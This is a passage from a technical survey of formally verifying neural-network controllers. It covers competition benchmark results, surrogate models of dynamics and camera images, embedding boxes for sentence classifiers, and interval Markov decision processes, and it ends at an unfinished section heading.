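Five tools entered the competition's neural network category in 2025. All but NNV returned in 2026, when Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, reused the same 12 benchmarks. These contain 23 questions, eight of which concern one aircraft collision-avoidance system. The organisers do not rank the tools. Each returning tool got the same results in both years:

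| Tool | Method for the motion | Proved | Violated | Unknown | Cruise control, 2025 | Cruise control, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | Zonotopes whose coefficients may multiply one another | 14 | 7 | 2 | 3.1 s | 3.2 s |
| CROWN-Reach | Taylor models | 14 | 7 | 1 | 2.5 s | 2.9 s |
| JuliaReach | Taylor models | 11 | 4 | 2 | 0.6 s | 0.5 s |
| NNV | Star sets, with CORA for nonlinear motion | 9 | 6 | 8 | 26.8 s | – |
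| immrax | Intervals and polytopes (sets with flat faces) | 4 | 2 | – | 0.07 s | 0.12 s |

Every tool proved the cruise control property, but it is easy to satisfy. A follower that ignored the lead car and held 30.2 m/s would still be about 67 m behind after 5 seconds, more than the required 52 m, and would not break the rule until the seventh second. The proofs therefore provide little evidence that the network handles a braking car well.

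The clearest progress in 2026 was in speed. JuliaReach's developers reworked its Taylor-model code, which cut the time for a double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14. The difficult benchmarks remained difficult:

- Spacecraft docking is still unsolved. CORA's simulations looked stable, but its reachable set "explodes over time". The organisers blame the property, in which the speed limit depends on the distance through square roots.
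- In the cart-pole benchmark, a cart balances a pole for 10 seconds with a new command every 0.02 s, which makes 500 periods. Only CORA proved the property, and only after it had shrunk every starting range to 40% of its original size.
- JuliaReach could not prove the quadrotor property for the full starting ranges. It succeeded with ranges a hundredth as wide.

All the networks have at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers, so most of the difficulty comes from the motion and from repeated interaction with the controller.

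As in the car-following example of the first section, the result of the collision-avoidance benchmark depends on the environment model. The system advises a pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot may choose among several accelerations that comply. The benchmark requires safety under every choice, but the organisers let tools that could not handle this efficiently assume a fixed rule. For an aircraft initially descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA, CROWN-Reach and NNV proved safety when the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, but all three found a violation when the pilot always chooses the one that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder. JuliaReach modelled only the pilot who chooses the middle acceleration.

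### Two models of the same controller

In 2025 the tools appeared to disagree on two benchmarks, which the organisers attribute to a difference in the models. Four tools modelled a controller that samples the state at fixed intervals and holds its command between samples, as the benchmarks specify. The tool immrax supports only continuous feedback, in which the network recalculates its command at every instant.

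On the Single Pendulum benchmark, a motor drives a ball on a light rod. With the benchmark's values for mass, length, gravity and friction, the equation of motion is

$$\ddot\theta = 2\sin\theta + 8T$$

where *θ* is the angle from upright in radians and *T* is the motor's torque. The pendulum starts at an angle between 1 and 1.175, moving away from upright at up to 0.2 radians per second. The network sets a new torque every 0.05 s. The property requires the angle to lie between 0 and 1 at all times from 0.5 s to 1 s.

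CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach and NNV proved this, but immrax reported a violation and showed a simulation from the upper corner of the starting ranges in which the angle was still above 1 after half a second.

Both results can be correct, because they concern different systems. In the lane example, suppose the offset starts at 1 m and must be at most 0.3 m after one second. With a new command every half second, the offset halves twice and ends at 0.25 m, so the property holds. With continuous feedback, the sideways speed falls as soon as the offset does, so the offset after one second is 1/*e*, or about 0.37 m, and the property fails. The sampled controller reduces the offset faster because it keeps applying an outdated, stronger command. Something similar may happen with the pendulum, where the deadline leaves little margin for one corner of the starting ranges.

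The four proofs are the relevant ones for a digital controller that runs every 0.05 s. They would not cover the same network running much faster, even though engineers normally expect faster updates to help.

The evidence for a disagreement on Attitude Control is weaker. This benchmark models a rotating rigid body that has six state variables and receives a new command every 0.1 s. Its angular velocity and orientation must not enter an unsafe region within 3 seconds. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved this, while NNV reached no conclusion. The table for immrax lists the property as violated, and the organisers write that immrax found a counterexample. But immrax's developers write that they "were able to verify the benchmark", and the accompanying plot shows a reachable set, not a failing run. The 2026 report repeats this contradiction. The benchmark's wording may have contributed to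 it, since the stated aim is to show that the specification "does not hold". On the other four questions that immrax answered, its results matched those of the tools that used sampling.

### Turning the dynamics into a network

Some researchers adapt the model of the dynamics to an existing verifier instead of building a special tool. If the dynamics are modelled as a neural network, they can connect it to the controller and give the combined network to an ordinary network verifier.

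The cersyve benchmark in the network verifiers' competition works this way. Kaulen and colleagues describe nine control tasks with two to six state variables. For each task, one file combines the dynamics, the safety constraints, the control policy and a safety certificate, which is a network *V* that marks a state *x* as safe when *V*(*x*) ≤ 0. The verifier checks two conditions for every state within fixed limits:

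- if *V*(*x*) ≤ 0, then *x* satisfies the safety constraints;
- if *V*(*x*) ≤ 0, then *V* is also at most zero one step later.

Together, these two conditions prove safety for unlimited time. If the system starts in a marked state, the second condition keeps it in marked states at every later step, and the first guarantees that all marked states are safe. The verifier only has to examine one step, so errors do not accumulate. The hard part is finding a suitable *V*. *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2024), by the benchmark's creators Yang, Hu and colleagues, retrains *V* on each counterexample until none remain. It reports that the marked region sometimes shrinks until it disappears.

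If the motion is linear, a network layer can reproduce it exactly. For nonlinear motion, Yang and colleagues train a second network to approximate the dynamics so that their mixed-integer solver can handle them.

LSNC-ReLU, another benchmark in the same competition, also replaces the dynamics. Its predecessor, in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), kept the nonlinear equations of a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. Ladner and colleagues explain that the new version replaces these equations with a shallow ReLU network trained to approximate the quadrotor, so the file no longer contains sines or cosines. The stability property requires a Lyapunov function *V*, which is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else, to fall at every step. If it does, the quadrotor approaches the goal.

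A proof of this kind is about the trained network, and it covers the original equations only if something accounts for the difference between the two. Suppose that the network's prediction of the next state is never wrong by more than *e*, and that *V* changes by at most *L* for each unit of change in the state. If the proof shows that *V* falls by at least a fraction *δ* of its value at each step under the network's dynamics, then under the original equations

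$$V(\text{next state}) \le (1-\delta)\,V(x) + L\,e$$

*V* is then guaranteed to fall only where it exceeds *Le*/*δ*. For example, with *L* = 1, *e* = 0.01 and *δ* = 0.1, the proof guarantees that *V* keeps falling until it reaches 0.1, but not that the system reaches the goal. Without a proved value for *e*, the proof guarantees nothing about the original equations. Ladner and colleagues do not mention such an error term when they describe LSNC-ReLU.

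A proof about trained dynamics can fail to hold for the original equations. Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021), in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, proved stability for several robots with trained dynamics. For a quadrotor in three dimensions, their Lyapunov function always fell under the network's dynamics but could rise under the original equations. They argue that trained dynamics are most useful where no accurate equations exist, as with soft robots or contact between objects. In those cases, the network's error has to be established from measurements. *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (2024) simply assumes that the dynamics are a known ReLU network. The linear enclosures that Akinwande and colleagues use avoid the problem because they contain the original function.

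### Proof by invariant in KeYmaera X

In KeYmaera X, the theorem prover that Strauss and Mitsch used for the car-following rule, a user writes the system as a hybrid program, which mixes software steps with differential equations. The user then proves the system safe with an invariant rather than by computing reachable sets. An invariant is a statement that is true at the start and that every pass through the control loop preserves, so it remains true after any number of passes.

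Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, explain the method with a deliberately simple car. Its position is *p*, its controller chooses the velocity *v* directly, and at most *T* seconds pass before the next choice. The car must keep *p* > 0. The program allows any *v* that satisfies

$$p + T v > 0$$

With such a *v*, the position stays positive until the next choice, even if that choice comes early. So *p* > 0 is an invariant, and the car is always safe. The proof covers every controller that obeys the rule. To verify a particular network, it is enough to show that its output obeys the rule whenever *p* > 0. This property involves only one run of the network.

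Prebet and colleagues applied this to a highway-driving challenge set for the ABZ 2025 conference. Their model has two cars in one straight lane, with the controlled car either ahead or behind. The other car may change its acceleration at any time within its limits. The controlled car reacts at least once every *T* seconds, and its available braking power may also vary within limits. They proved that the cars never collide, however long the trip, if the controller obeys the derived rules. The limits are symbols, so the theorem holds for all values that meet a few basic conditions. It also allows irregular reaction times, which avoids the choice of sampling model that separated immrax from the other tools.

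This theorem does not make the trained networks safe. KeYmaera X's companion method ModelPlex turns the model into an arithmetic formula that each action must satisfy. Engineers can use the formula to replace an unsafe action with a fallback while the car is driving, to restrict the network to its most likely safe action, or to verify the network in advance. For advance verification, Prebet and colleagues used their own tool, NCubeV, because the formulas multiply variables together and combine many conditions, which standard network verifiers do not support.

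They checked two networks trained in the challenge's simulator and found numerous counterexamples, which are states where the network chooses an action that the proven rules don't allow, so the theorem no longer rules out a collision. They also found that the simulator did not match the challenge's written specification. They tried to fix the inconsistencies, and regard the remaining counterexamples as a sign of further problems in the training environment. A network trained in a simulator whose physics differ from the specification can learn behaviour that the specification would make unsafe, and tests in the same simulator may never reveal it.

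## Modelling what the network sees: images and text

Most controllers in the previous section received a few numbers with a physical meaning, such as a distance and a speed. When a controller works from camera images, the loop also includes a camera that turns the state of the world into a picture. The verifier needs a model of this step too, and no equations of motion exist for it. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, give the example of a requirement about "all images with a car that is 5 meters ahead". The image also depends on the look of the car, the weather and everything else on the road, and nobody can write an equation that gives every possible image.

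### Why small pixel changes are not enough

Much of the work on image networks avoids this problem by starting from one test image and letting each pixel change by a small amount. The resulting input set is precise, but it leaves out many ordinary changes. Suppose a runway marking has a brightness of 200, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and a cloud dims it by 20%, to 160. That is a change of 40 steps, whereas the questions about vision transformers in the 2026 competition allowed a change of only one step.

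Enlarging the permitted change to 40 steps does not solve the problem, because the input set would then include an image in which the marking has dropped to 160 while the concrete is still at 180. No cloud can make the marking darker than the concrete, so a counterexample based on this image would be spurious.

A better model describes the change by its cause. A semantic feature is a property of the scene that a person could name, such as the light level, the viewing angle or a skid mark. Changing it usually alters many pixels together. In the example, a number *b* between 0.8 and 1 describes the cloud, so the two pixels become 200*b* and 180*b*, and the marking stays brighter for every *b*. Both expressions are linear in *b*, so an extra layer at the front of the network can produce them exactly, and the verifier searches over one number instead of every pixel.

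Most features lack such a simple formula, but researchers can train a network to produce the altered images. In one benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, a trained network slants handwritten digits and passes them to a classifier. The verifier must prove that the classifier recognises every slanted version that the first network can produce within a given range.

### A generated runway

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, by four researchers at Stanford University, extends this idea to a closed loop. Its example is a Cessna 208B that taxis down a runway at 5 m/s with a camera on its right wing. From each image, a network estimates the aircraft's distance *p* from the centre line, in metres, and its heading error *θ*, which is the angle between the aircraft and the runway in degrees. A fixed formula then gives the steering angle:

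$$\phi = -0.74\,p - 0.44\,\theta$$

If the estimates are correct, an aircraft 5 m from the runway's centre line and parallel to it steers 3.7° back towards the centre. The goal was to prove that the aircraft never leaves the runway, which extends 10 m to either side of the centre line, and that the controller guides it towards the centre.

The Stanford team recorded 10,000 images in the flight simulator X-Plane 11, at random positions and headings along a 200-metre stretch of one runway. The original images had 200 × 360 pixels, according to ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues. The team cropped them, removed the colour and reduced them to 8 × 16 pixels.

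They used these images to train a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of a generator network that produces images and a discriminator network that learns to distinguish them from recorded ones. Training adjusts the generator until the discriminator can no longer do this reliably. Their generator has four inputs: *p*, *θ* and two noise inputs with no fixed meaning. The noise is meant to account for whatever else changes the picture, such as whether the camera sees a dash of the centre line or a gap.

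The generator has 128 outputs, one for each pixel, and the controller's network has 128 inputs, so the two can be joined into a single network. The combined network turns a position, a heading and two noise values into the estimates that set the steering angle. Its four inputs are few enough for branch and bound. The researchers divided the positions and headings into 16,384 cells, bounded the steering angle in each cell for all noise values, and followed the aircraft from cell to cell with the grid method of the previous section.

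Verification tools also restricted the design of the generator. The first version used convolutional layers, which most tools could not handle, so the team trained a plain ReLU network to imitate it. They also tried training a ReLU network directly against the discriminator. That network apparently produced only images of the gaps between dashes, a common failure known as mode collapse, so a proof based on it would not have covered any image with a dash.

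With the better generator, the verifier proved that the aircraft stays on the runway wherever on it the aircraft starts, if the heading error is reasonably small. It reached no conclusion for aircraft near the edge that point outwards, which probably have no room to turn. For the second property, the aircraft could start anywhere on the runway with a heading error of up to 10°. Within 16 seconds, the reachable set shrank to a region near the centre and stayed there.

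These proofs cover every image that the generator can produce from the permitted inputs, and no others. The generator imitates a simulator on one stretch of runway, and the researchers left other weather and times of day to later work. The proofs also exclude ordinary pixel noise, although an earlier study found sequences of noise that could steer an aircraft off the runway. The researchers narrowed the range of the generator's noise inputs from [−1, 1] to [−0.8, 0.8] after their first verification results revealed odd artefacts at the edges of the range. This removes unrealistic images, but it also makes the environment model smaller and the properties easier to prove.

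### Recall

The researchers measured how well the generator covers the recorded images. For each recorded image $o_i$, taken in state $s_i$, they used a network verifier to find the closest image that the generator *G* can produce:

$$d_i = \min_{z}\; \lVert G(z, s_i) - o_i \rVert$$

Here *z* denotes the noise inputs, and the bars denote the straight-line distance between two lists of pixel values. Recall is the share of recorded images whose distance $d_i$ is below a chosen limit. It was clearly higher for the generator that imitated the convolutional one than for the generator with mode collapse, and it did not fall much when the team narrowed the noise range.

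Recall is useful for comparing generators, but it does not extend the proof to the recorded images. A distance of 1 is equivalent to one pixel changing from black to white, or to all 128 pixels shifting by about 9% of the full brightness range. The proof does not cover an image at that distance unless the verifier also allows pixel noise of that size on top of the generator's output, which the researchers planned to explore. They also measured recall on the training images, so it is weak evidence of how well the generator covers new ones.

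### Joining several control periods

The original method loses precision in two ways. It stores separate ranges for the aircraft's state and the steering angle, which discards the relation between them. It also rounds the reachable set up to whole cells after every control period. Cai and colleagues addressed the first problem by adding the equations of motion to the joined network. To address the rounding, they unrolled the loop, chaining together the networks for two or three periods and rounding up only at the end.

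For the aircraft, they first tried α,β-CROWN, but it failed because its initial range for the steering angle was so wide that the tangent in the equations of motion became infinite. They used star sets instead. After convergence, the reachable set covered 661 cells with the original method, 383 with the equations of motion included, and 240 with two periods joined.

The second system Cai and colleagues studied is a car that must stop before it hits a stationary vehicle. The images have 24 times as many values as the runway images, and the generator receives the distance and four noise inputs. They divided distances of up to 60 m and speeds of up to 30 m/s into 10,000 cells and tested two controllers, each with a matching generator.

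| | Convolutional networks | Networks with transformer layers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in simulation | 3,463 | 3,517 |
| Proved safe, one period at a time | 0 | 390 |
| Proved safe, two periods joined | 384 | 2,890 |
| Proved safe, three periods joined | 2,669 | 5,707 |
| Undecided after all three methods | 3,868 | 776 |

The zero in the table comes from the rounding. A car in the slowest row of cells moves at 0.3 m/s or less, so it covers at most 1.5 cm in a control period of 0.05 s. Each cell is 60 cm long, but a car near the front edge of its cell can still enter the next one. The program then treats that whole cell as reachable and repeats the calculation. After about a hundred periods, the enclosure has crossed all 60 m to the obstacle, even if the real car has almost stopped.

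The proofs cover only noise inputs between −0.01 and 0.01. Cai and colleagues say that wider ranges and more noise inputs will require faster methods. They add that a proof for the generated images does not guarantee safety in the real world.

The 2026 competition includes a check on generators of this type. The user requests a picture of a vehicle at a certain distance, and the discriminator estimates the distance from the generated picture. The verifier has to prove that, for every permitted noise value, the estimate stays close to the requested distance. This can expose a generator that ignores the requested distance, but it compares the generator with another trained network, not with real camera images.

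### Matching the controller's actions

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, remove the noise inputs from their surrogate, so the physical state alone determines the image. They argue that because noise has no physical meaning, nobody can say which values are realistic. The verifier must therefore allow a wide range of values, which produces many images that the camera would never record.

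They also change what the surrogate has to get right. The controller is the only part of the loop that uses the image, so an error in the background does no harm if the controller ignores the background. With *P* for the real camera, $\hat P$ for the surrogate and *C* for the controller, the aim is to find

$$\arg\min_{\hat P}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\,\big\lVert C(\hat P(s)) - C(P(s)) \big\rVert$$

This is the surrogate with the smallest average difference between the controller's action on the generated image and its action on the real one. The average is over states *s* drawn uniformly from the state space.

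They train on a combination of action error and pixel error. They give more weight to pixel error in the parts of the image that matter to the controller, which they find by blanking out one small patch at a time and recording how much the action changes. On MountainCar, a standard test in which a car must climb out of a valley, adding the action error to the training increased the pixel error from 0.0023 to 0.0029 but reduced the average action error from 0.248 to 0.018. At the highest action weight they tried, the action error barely fell further, and the pixel error was 2.8 to 10.8 times what it was without the action term. The surrogate then "fits the given controller rather than the camera", so it would be a poor model for any other controller.

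Geng and colleagues compared their surrogate with a GAN on MountainCar, two other standard control tasks and a braking car in the driving simulator CARLA. For each set of starting states, the verifier calculated a range for the margin by which the system satisfies or violates the property. If the range includes zero, the result is inconclusive. The ranges were 1.9 to 69 times narrower with the new surrogate than with the GAN. The largest improvement was on CartPole, a task in which a cart balances a pole. The average width there fell from 0.963 to 0.014.

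These benchmarks suit a surrogate without noise, because Geng and colleagues define the camera as a function that returns one image for each state. On a real road, the same distance and speed can occur in sunshine or rain. Removing the noise removes this variation from the model, so the tighter result covers fewer of the images the camera could record. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their surrogate may perform poorly with large changes in lighting and with cluttered backgrounds.

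They report another result for CartPole, which comes from how they split the starting states rather than from the surrogate. Splitting every variable in half left 21.88% of the starting states undecided after 800 seconds, while their rule left 8.18%. For each variable, the rule simulates the system from the middle of each half and adds up the differences between the controller's actions in the two runs. It then splits the variable with the largest total. This is often the cart's speed, which a single image does not show and which hardly affects the property directly, but which changes where the cart appears in later images and therefore what the controller does.

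Even the narrower results apply only to the loop with the surrogate in it. For the braking car, whose braking force ranges from 0 to 1, the average action error was 0.025, but an average does not bound the error in the worst state. As with trained dynamics, the proof would cover the real camera only if the verifier also allowed for a proven bound on the error. Geng and colleagues propose, as later work, a statistical bound on the difference between the surrogate loop and the real one.

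### Calculating the image from geometry

In simple scenes, a modeller can calculate the image instead of training a network to produce it. An ideal camera with a focal length of *f* pixels shows an object of width *w* at distance *d* with a width of

$$\frac{f\,w}{d}$$

pixels. With *f* = 1,000, a car 1.8 m wide takes up 90 pixels at 20 m and 72 pixels at 25 m. If the car is straight ahead and somewhere between these distances, the middle 72 pixels must show it, another 9 on either side may show it, and the rest cannot. No training data is involved, so the proof covers every real image of a scene that matches the description, provided that the camera behaves like the ideal one.

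The description must include everything in view that could affect the network. Geng and colleagues say that models based on such descriptions work well for runway landings and lane keeping but poorly in unstructured surroundings. Cai and colleagues make the same criticism of a geometric model that Habeeb and colleagues published in 2023.

MetaRoom, the indoor-camera benchmark in the 2026 competition, uses a dense cloud of measured points instead of a formula. Its designers calculated how the points would appear as the camera moves or turns slightly, and stored the lowest and highest value of each pixel. Any network verifier can handle these ranges, but they discard the relations between pixels, as the 40-step range did for the runway marking. That may be one reason the permitted movements are so small.

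### Modelling the error instead of the image

The verifier can also work without images, using a single model in place of both the camera and the network that reads its images. This model represents only how far the network's estimate may be from the true value.

One such model is a confusion matrix, a table of how often the network gives each answer for each true situation. Suppose engineers test a taxiing network on images taken from the left of the centre line, and it answers "left" for 95% of them, "centre" for 4% and "right" for 1%. The verifier can treat these percentages as probabilities and calculate the chance that the aircraft leaves the runway, using the Markov models described in the next section.

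The result depends on whether the test images represent those the aircraft will encounter, and on whether mistakes on consecutive images are independent. If they are, the chance of five mistaken "right" answers in a row is 1 in 10 billion. But consecutive images look alike, so if a skid mark causes the first mistake and remains in view, the chance of five in a row may be close to 1 in 100.

A perception contract, a method that Astorga and colleagues described in 2023, sets limits on the error instead of probabilities. In the lane example from the previous section, the vehicle's offset *x* halved in every control period. If the measurement of *x* is wrong by *ε*, the next offset is

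$$x - 0.5\,(x + \varepsilon) = 0.5\,x - 0.5\,\varepsilon$$

Suppose the contract limits *ε* to 1 m in either direction. A vehicle within 1 m of the centre then stays within 1 m, because neither term can exceed 0.5 m. This proof holds in any weather for any camera and network that satisfy the contract, but it does not show that a particular camera and network do. Proving that would again require a model of the images, so in practice the evidence comes from tests. Engineers can also work backwards from the safety property to find the largest error the contract can allow.

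### Boxes around sentences

Text presents a similar problem, because no formula lists all the ways to ask a question. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) considers a chatbot that must say it is a machine when a user asks. People may write "Are you a robot?", "Am i texting to a real human?" or many other versions, and a classifier has to recognise them all. A second classifier detects medical questions so that a chatbot can avoid giving dangerous advice.

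Their method underlies safeNLP, the sentence-classifier benchmark in the 2026 competition. Sentence-BERT, a language model, first converts each sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding. Sentences with similar meanings are meant to have similar embeddings. A small network then classifies a list of 30 numbers.

The designers built each input set in three steps:

1. They took a sentence that the classifier should recognise and produced variants of it, with typing errors, changed words or, with the help of a chatbot, new phrasing.
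2. They converted the sentence and its variants into embeddings.
3. They drew the smallest box that contains all of these points, which amounts to a lower and an upper limit for each of the 30 numbers.

The verifier must prove that the network gives the right answer for every point in the box. The proof applies only to the small network, because Sentence-BERT embeds the text before the box is defined.

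Whether such a proof is useful depends on which sentences have embeddings inside the box. Casadio and colleagues tested this for the robot question by generating 144,500 variants of 3,400 sentences and counting how many had embeddings in at least one box. The table compares four ways to draw the boxes and gives the share of boxes that ERAN, a verifier based on enclosures, could verify for a network without special training.

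| Boxes | Variants inside | Boxes proved |
|---|---|---|
| Each number within 0.005 of the original sentence | 1.95% | 88.67% |
| Each number within 0.05 of the original sentence | 38.47% | 0% |
| Around each sentence and its word-level variants | 47.67% | 1.80% |
| One box for all the sentences, reduced to exclude known wrong ones | 50.91% | 0% |

The smallest boxes are easy to verify but contain almost nothing except the sentence they started from. Boxes drawn around variants of a sentence contain more of the intended sentences than cubes of about the same volume, and are slightly easier to verify. Marabou, an exact verifier, succeeded on 11.69% of these boxes, and on 45.12% after Casadio and colleagues trained the network on the worst points they could find inside them.

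The proofs still cover less than 47.67% of the variants, because that figure counts variants in all the boxes, including boxes that no verifier has proved. The test variants also came from the same original sentences as the boxes, and partly from the same kinds of alteration, so they are weak evidence of how people would phrase the question in their own words. For the medical questions, boxes drawn around rephrased sentences contained 28.74% of the variants.

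A box can also contain sentences that do not belong in it. Suppose embeddings have two numbers, and a sentence lies at (0, 0) and its one variant at (1, 1). The smallest box around them also contains the corner (1, 0), which is far from both. A box in 30 dimensions has about a billion corners, but each box in the third row of the table is built from only seven points, a sentence and its six variants.

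Most points in a box correspond to no sentence and are harmless. The danger is that the box may also contain a sentence with a different meaning. Casadio and colleagues asked a chatbot to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" One result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is no longer a question about whether the user is talking to a machine. If its embedding lies in a verified box, the proof guarantees that the network will misclassify it.

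A box shrunk to exclude every unwanted sentence in the dataset may still contain unwanted sentences that nobody has collected. Researchers also cannot inspect a box's contents directly, because no function turns a point back into a sentence. Casadio and colleagues therefore propose reporting how often unwanted sentences fall into the boxes, alongside the share of boxes proved and the share of intended sentences inside them.

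The opposite direction is easy because Sentence-BERT can convert any sentence into a point. A chatbot could convert each incoming message and compare the resulting 30 numbers with the limits of the proved boxes. This would show whether a proof covers the message, but not whether the message has the meaning the box was built to represent.

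## Modelling chance, people and other agents

Unlike the runway and the stationary vehicle in the previous section, other drivers and pedestrians make decisions that a modeller can't calculate in advance. The modeller can either allow every decision within some limits or assign a probability to each one.

A nondeterministic model, like that of the lead car in the first section, allows several behaviours without giving their probabilities. In city traffic, where any pedestrian might step out at any moment, such a model tends to produce too many spurious counterexamples. A probabilistic model can assign this a low probability. The verifier then calculates the probability of a collision, and somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

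### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) combines the two approaches. Each state has a set of actions, and each action in that state has a probability of leading to each possible next state. The choice of action is nondeterministic, and the next state is random. If every state has only one action, the model is a Markov chain. In both models, the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier events. Tables of a camera network's error rates, such as the confusion matrix in the previous section, can supply some of these probabilities.

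Suppose that in each second, the driver in the next lane either watches the road or reads a phone. The model gives no probability for this choice. It gives a 0.001 chance of drifting out of the lane during a second of watching and a 0.01 chance during a second of reading. The verifier calculates the highest possible chance of a hazard one step at a time:

$$V_{n+1}(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\, V_n(s')$$

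Here $V_n(s)$ is the highest chance of reaching a hazard within *n* steps from state *s*, and it is always 1 if *s* is a hazard. In the example, $V_1$ is 0.01 and $V_2$ is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0199. For a driver who reads all the time, the chance within ten steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. If the controller chooses the actions instead of the environment, the verifier looks for the action that makes the chance lowest.

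### Probabilities estimated from data

The figure of 0.01 has to come from observations. If researchers saw 10 drifts in 1,000 seconds of phone reading, the estimate is 0.01, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.005 to 0.018. Rounding the upper limit to 0.02 gives these results:

| Chance per step | Chance of at least one hazard in ten steps |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | 4.9% |
| 0.01 | 9.6% |
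| 0.02 | 18.3% |

If the property allows a risk of at most 10%, a verifier that treats the estimate of 0.01 as exact will prove the property, even though the data are compatible with a risk almost twice as high. Unobserved events are more dangerous still, because an estimate of zero removes them from the model. Yet 1,000 steps without a drift are compatible with a drift probability of almost 0.004 per step.

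An interval MDP replaces each probability with a range. To find the worst case, the verifier must choose a value from each range so that the probabilities add up to 1. *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a survey by Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), describes a quick way to do this. The program first gives every possible next state its lower limit. It then assigns the remaining probability, starting with the most harmful state and filling each state to its upper limit before moving on.

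For example, another car cuts in, and three outcomes are possible:

| Next state | Chance of a crash from there | Permitted probability | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 1 | 0.005 to 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| Near miss | 0.4 | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Clear road | 0 | 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.945 |

The lower limits add up to 0.855, which leaves 0.145 of probability to distribute. The worst case adds 0.015 to the crash, 0.10 to the near miss and the remaining 0.03 to the clear road. The chance of a crash is then 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 8%, compared with 2.5% in the best case. The verifier repeats this calculation for every state and action at each step. Suilen and colleagues describe the result as a game in which the system picks an action and an opponent called nature then picks the probabilities.

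Intervals can be needlessly wide, because they allow several probabilities to be extreme at once even when the data make that combination unlikely. A convex MDP can use other sets of distributions, such as all those under which the observed data would be reasonably likely. A convex set contains every mixture of its members, which keeps the worst case easy to compute. Seshia and colleagues recommend convex MDPs for models with learned probabilities.

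### When the chances change or depend on each other

The bounds of 4.9% and 18.3% assumed one unknown chance that stays the same for all ten steps. Suppose instead that the environment may choose a new value between 0.005 and 0.02 at each step. The chance of at least one hazard is then

$$1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_{10})$$

Raising any of the ten values raises the result, so the worst choice is still 0.02 every time and the bounds do not change. Suilen and colleagues cite a general theorem of this kind, which covers the usual objectives when the choice of probabilities for one state and action does not restrict the choice for another.

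For properties that depend on a count, the bounds can differ between a fixed chance and one that varies from step to step. Suppose the chance of a hazard at each step lies between 0.2 and 0.8, and the property is that exactly one hazard occurs in two steps. If the chance has the same value *p* at both steps, the probability is 2*p*(1 − *p*), at most 50%. If the chance is 0.8 at one step and 0.2 at the other, the probability is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. A verifier that lets the chance vary therefore over-approximates an environment in which it is fixed.

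Dependence between steps causes a different problem. Suppose the road is wet on one trip in ten, and the chance of a hazard at each step is 0.1 on a wet road and zero on a dry one. The average chance per step is still 0.01, but the chance of at least one hazard in ten steps on a wet road is 65%. The bounds hold only if the chance stays within its interval at every step, whatever has happened before. If the interval describes only the average chance at each step, and the steps may depend on each other in any way, the chance of at least one hazard in ten steps can be anywhere from 0.5% to 20%.

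Adding "wet" and "dry" to the states solves this if researchers can observe the condition. If they cannot, they may still know how it affects each step. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) gives the example of a Mars rover that communicates over two satellite channels of unknown reliability, *θ*₁ and *θ*₂. The chance of contact at each position is a known combination of the two reliabilities.

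Suppose the data from one position show that *θ*₁ lies between 0.6 and 0.8, and the data from another show that the average of *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ lies between 0.5 and 0.6. Then *θ*₂ must lie between 2 × 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.2 and 2 × 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.6. If the chance of contact at a third position depends only on *θ*₂, these bounds limit that chance even if the rover has never been there.

Finding the best policy under such shared unknowns is NP-hard in general, so the researchers compute a tighter interval for each probability and then let the environment choose within the intervals independently, which over-approximates its possible behaviour. With 100,000 simulated runs and 99.9% confidence, ordinary intervals gave bounds of 0 and 0.797 on the rover's chance of completing its task. The tighter intervals gave bounds of 0.488 and 0.515, and the calculation took 115 seconds instead of 92. The simulated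 data came from models with exactly the assumed structure. With real data the structure may be wrong, and the method can sometimes detect this by finding that no values of the unknowns fit all the intervals.

### Learning the probabilities with a guarantee

A guarantee for a whole model must account for the chance that any of its intervals is wrong. If a model has an interval for each of a million unknown probabilities, and the total chance of error may be at most 0.1%, the simplest method is to allow each interval a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong.

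Collecting data in stages also makes it harder to guarantee that the result is correct. A typical program samples the system, computes intervals and solves the interval MDP, then repeats these steps with more data until the answer is precise enough. In *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) point out that most earlier methods used their full error allowance at every attempt, which invalidates their proofs of correctness. Twenty independent 95% intervals would all be right only 36% of the time. Repeated attempts on growing data are not independent, but a program that stops when the result looks good can still stop when the result is wrong.

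Their remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with a single guarantee that all of them contain the true value, however long the series, so the program can stop at any time. Because the method also uses the overlap between successive data sets, it needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best method.

For properties over unlimited time, no amount of data is enough unless the modeller also knows which transitions are possible or a minimum probability for each. Kueffner and colleagues give the example of a coin that has only ever landed tails. Heads will eventually appear if it has any chance at all and never will otherwise, but a finite number of throws cannot distinguish the two cases. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) deals with a related problem in verification. If a transition's probability interval includes zero,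 the environment can remove that transition, which makes some standard methods unsound.

### Programs that generate traffic

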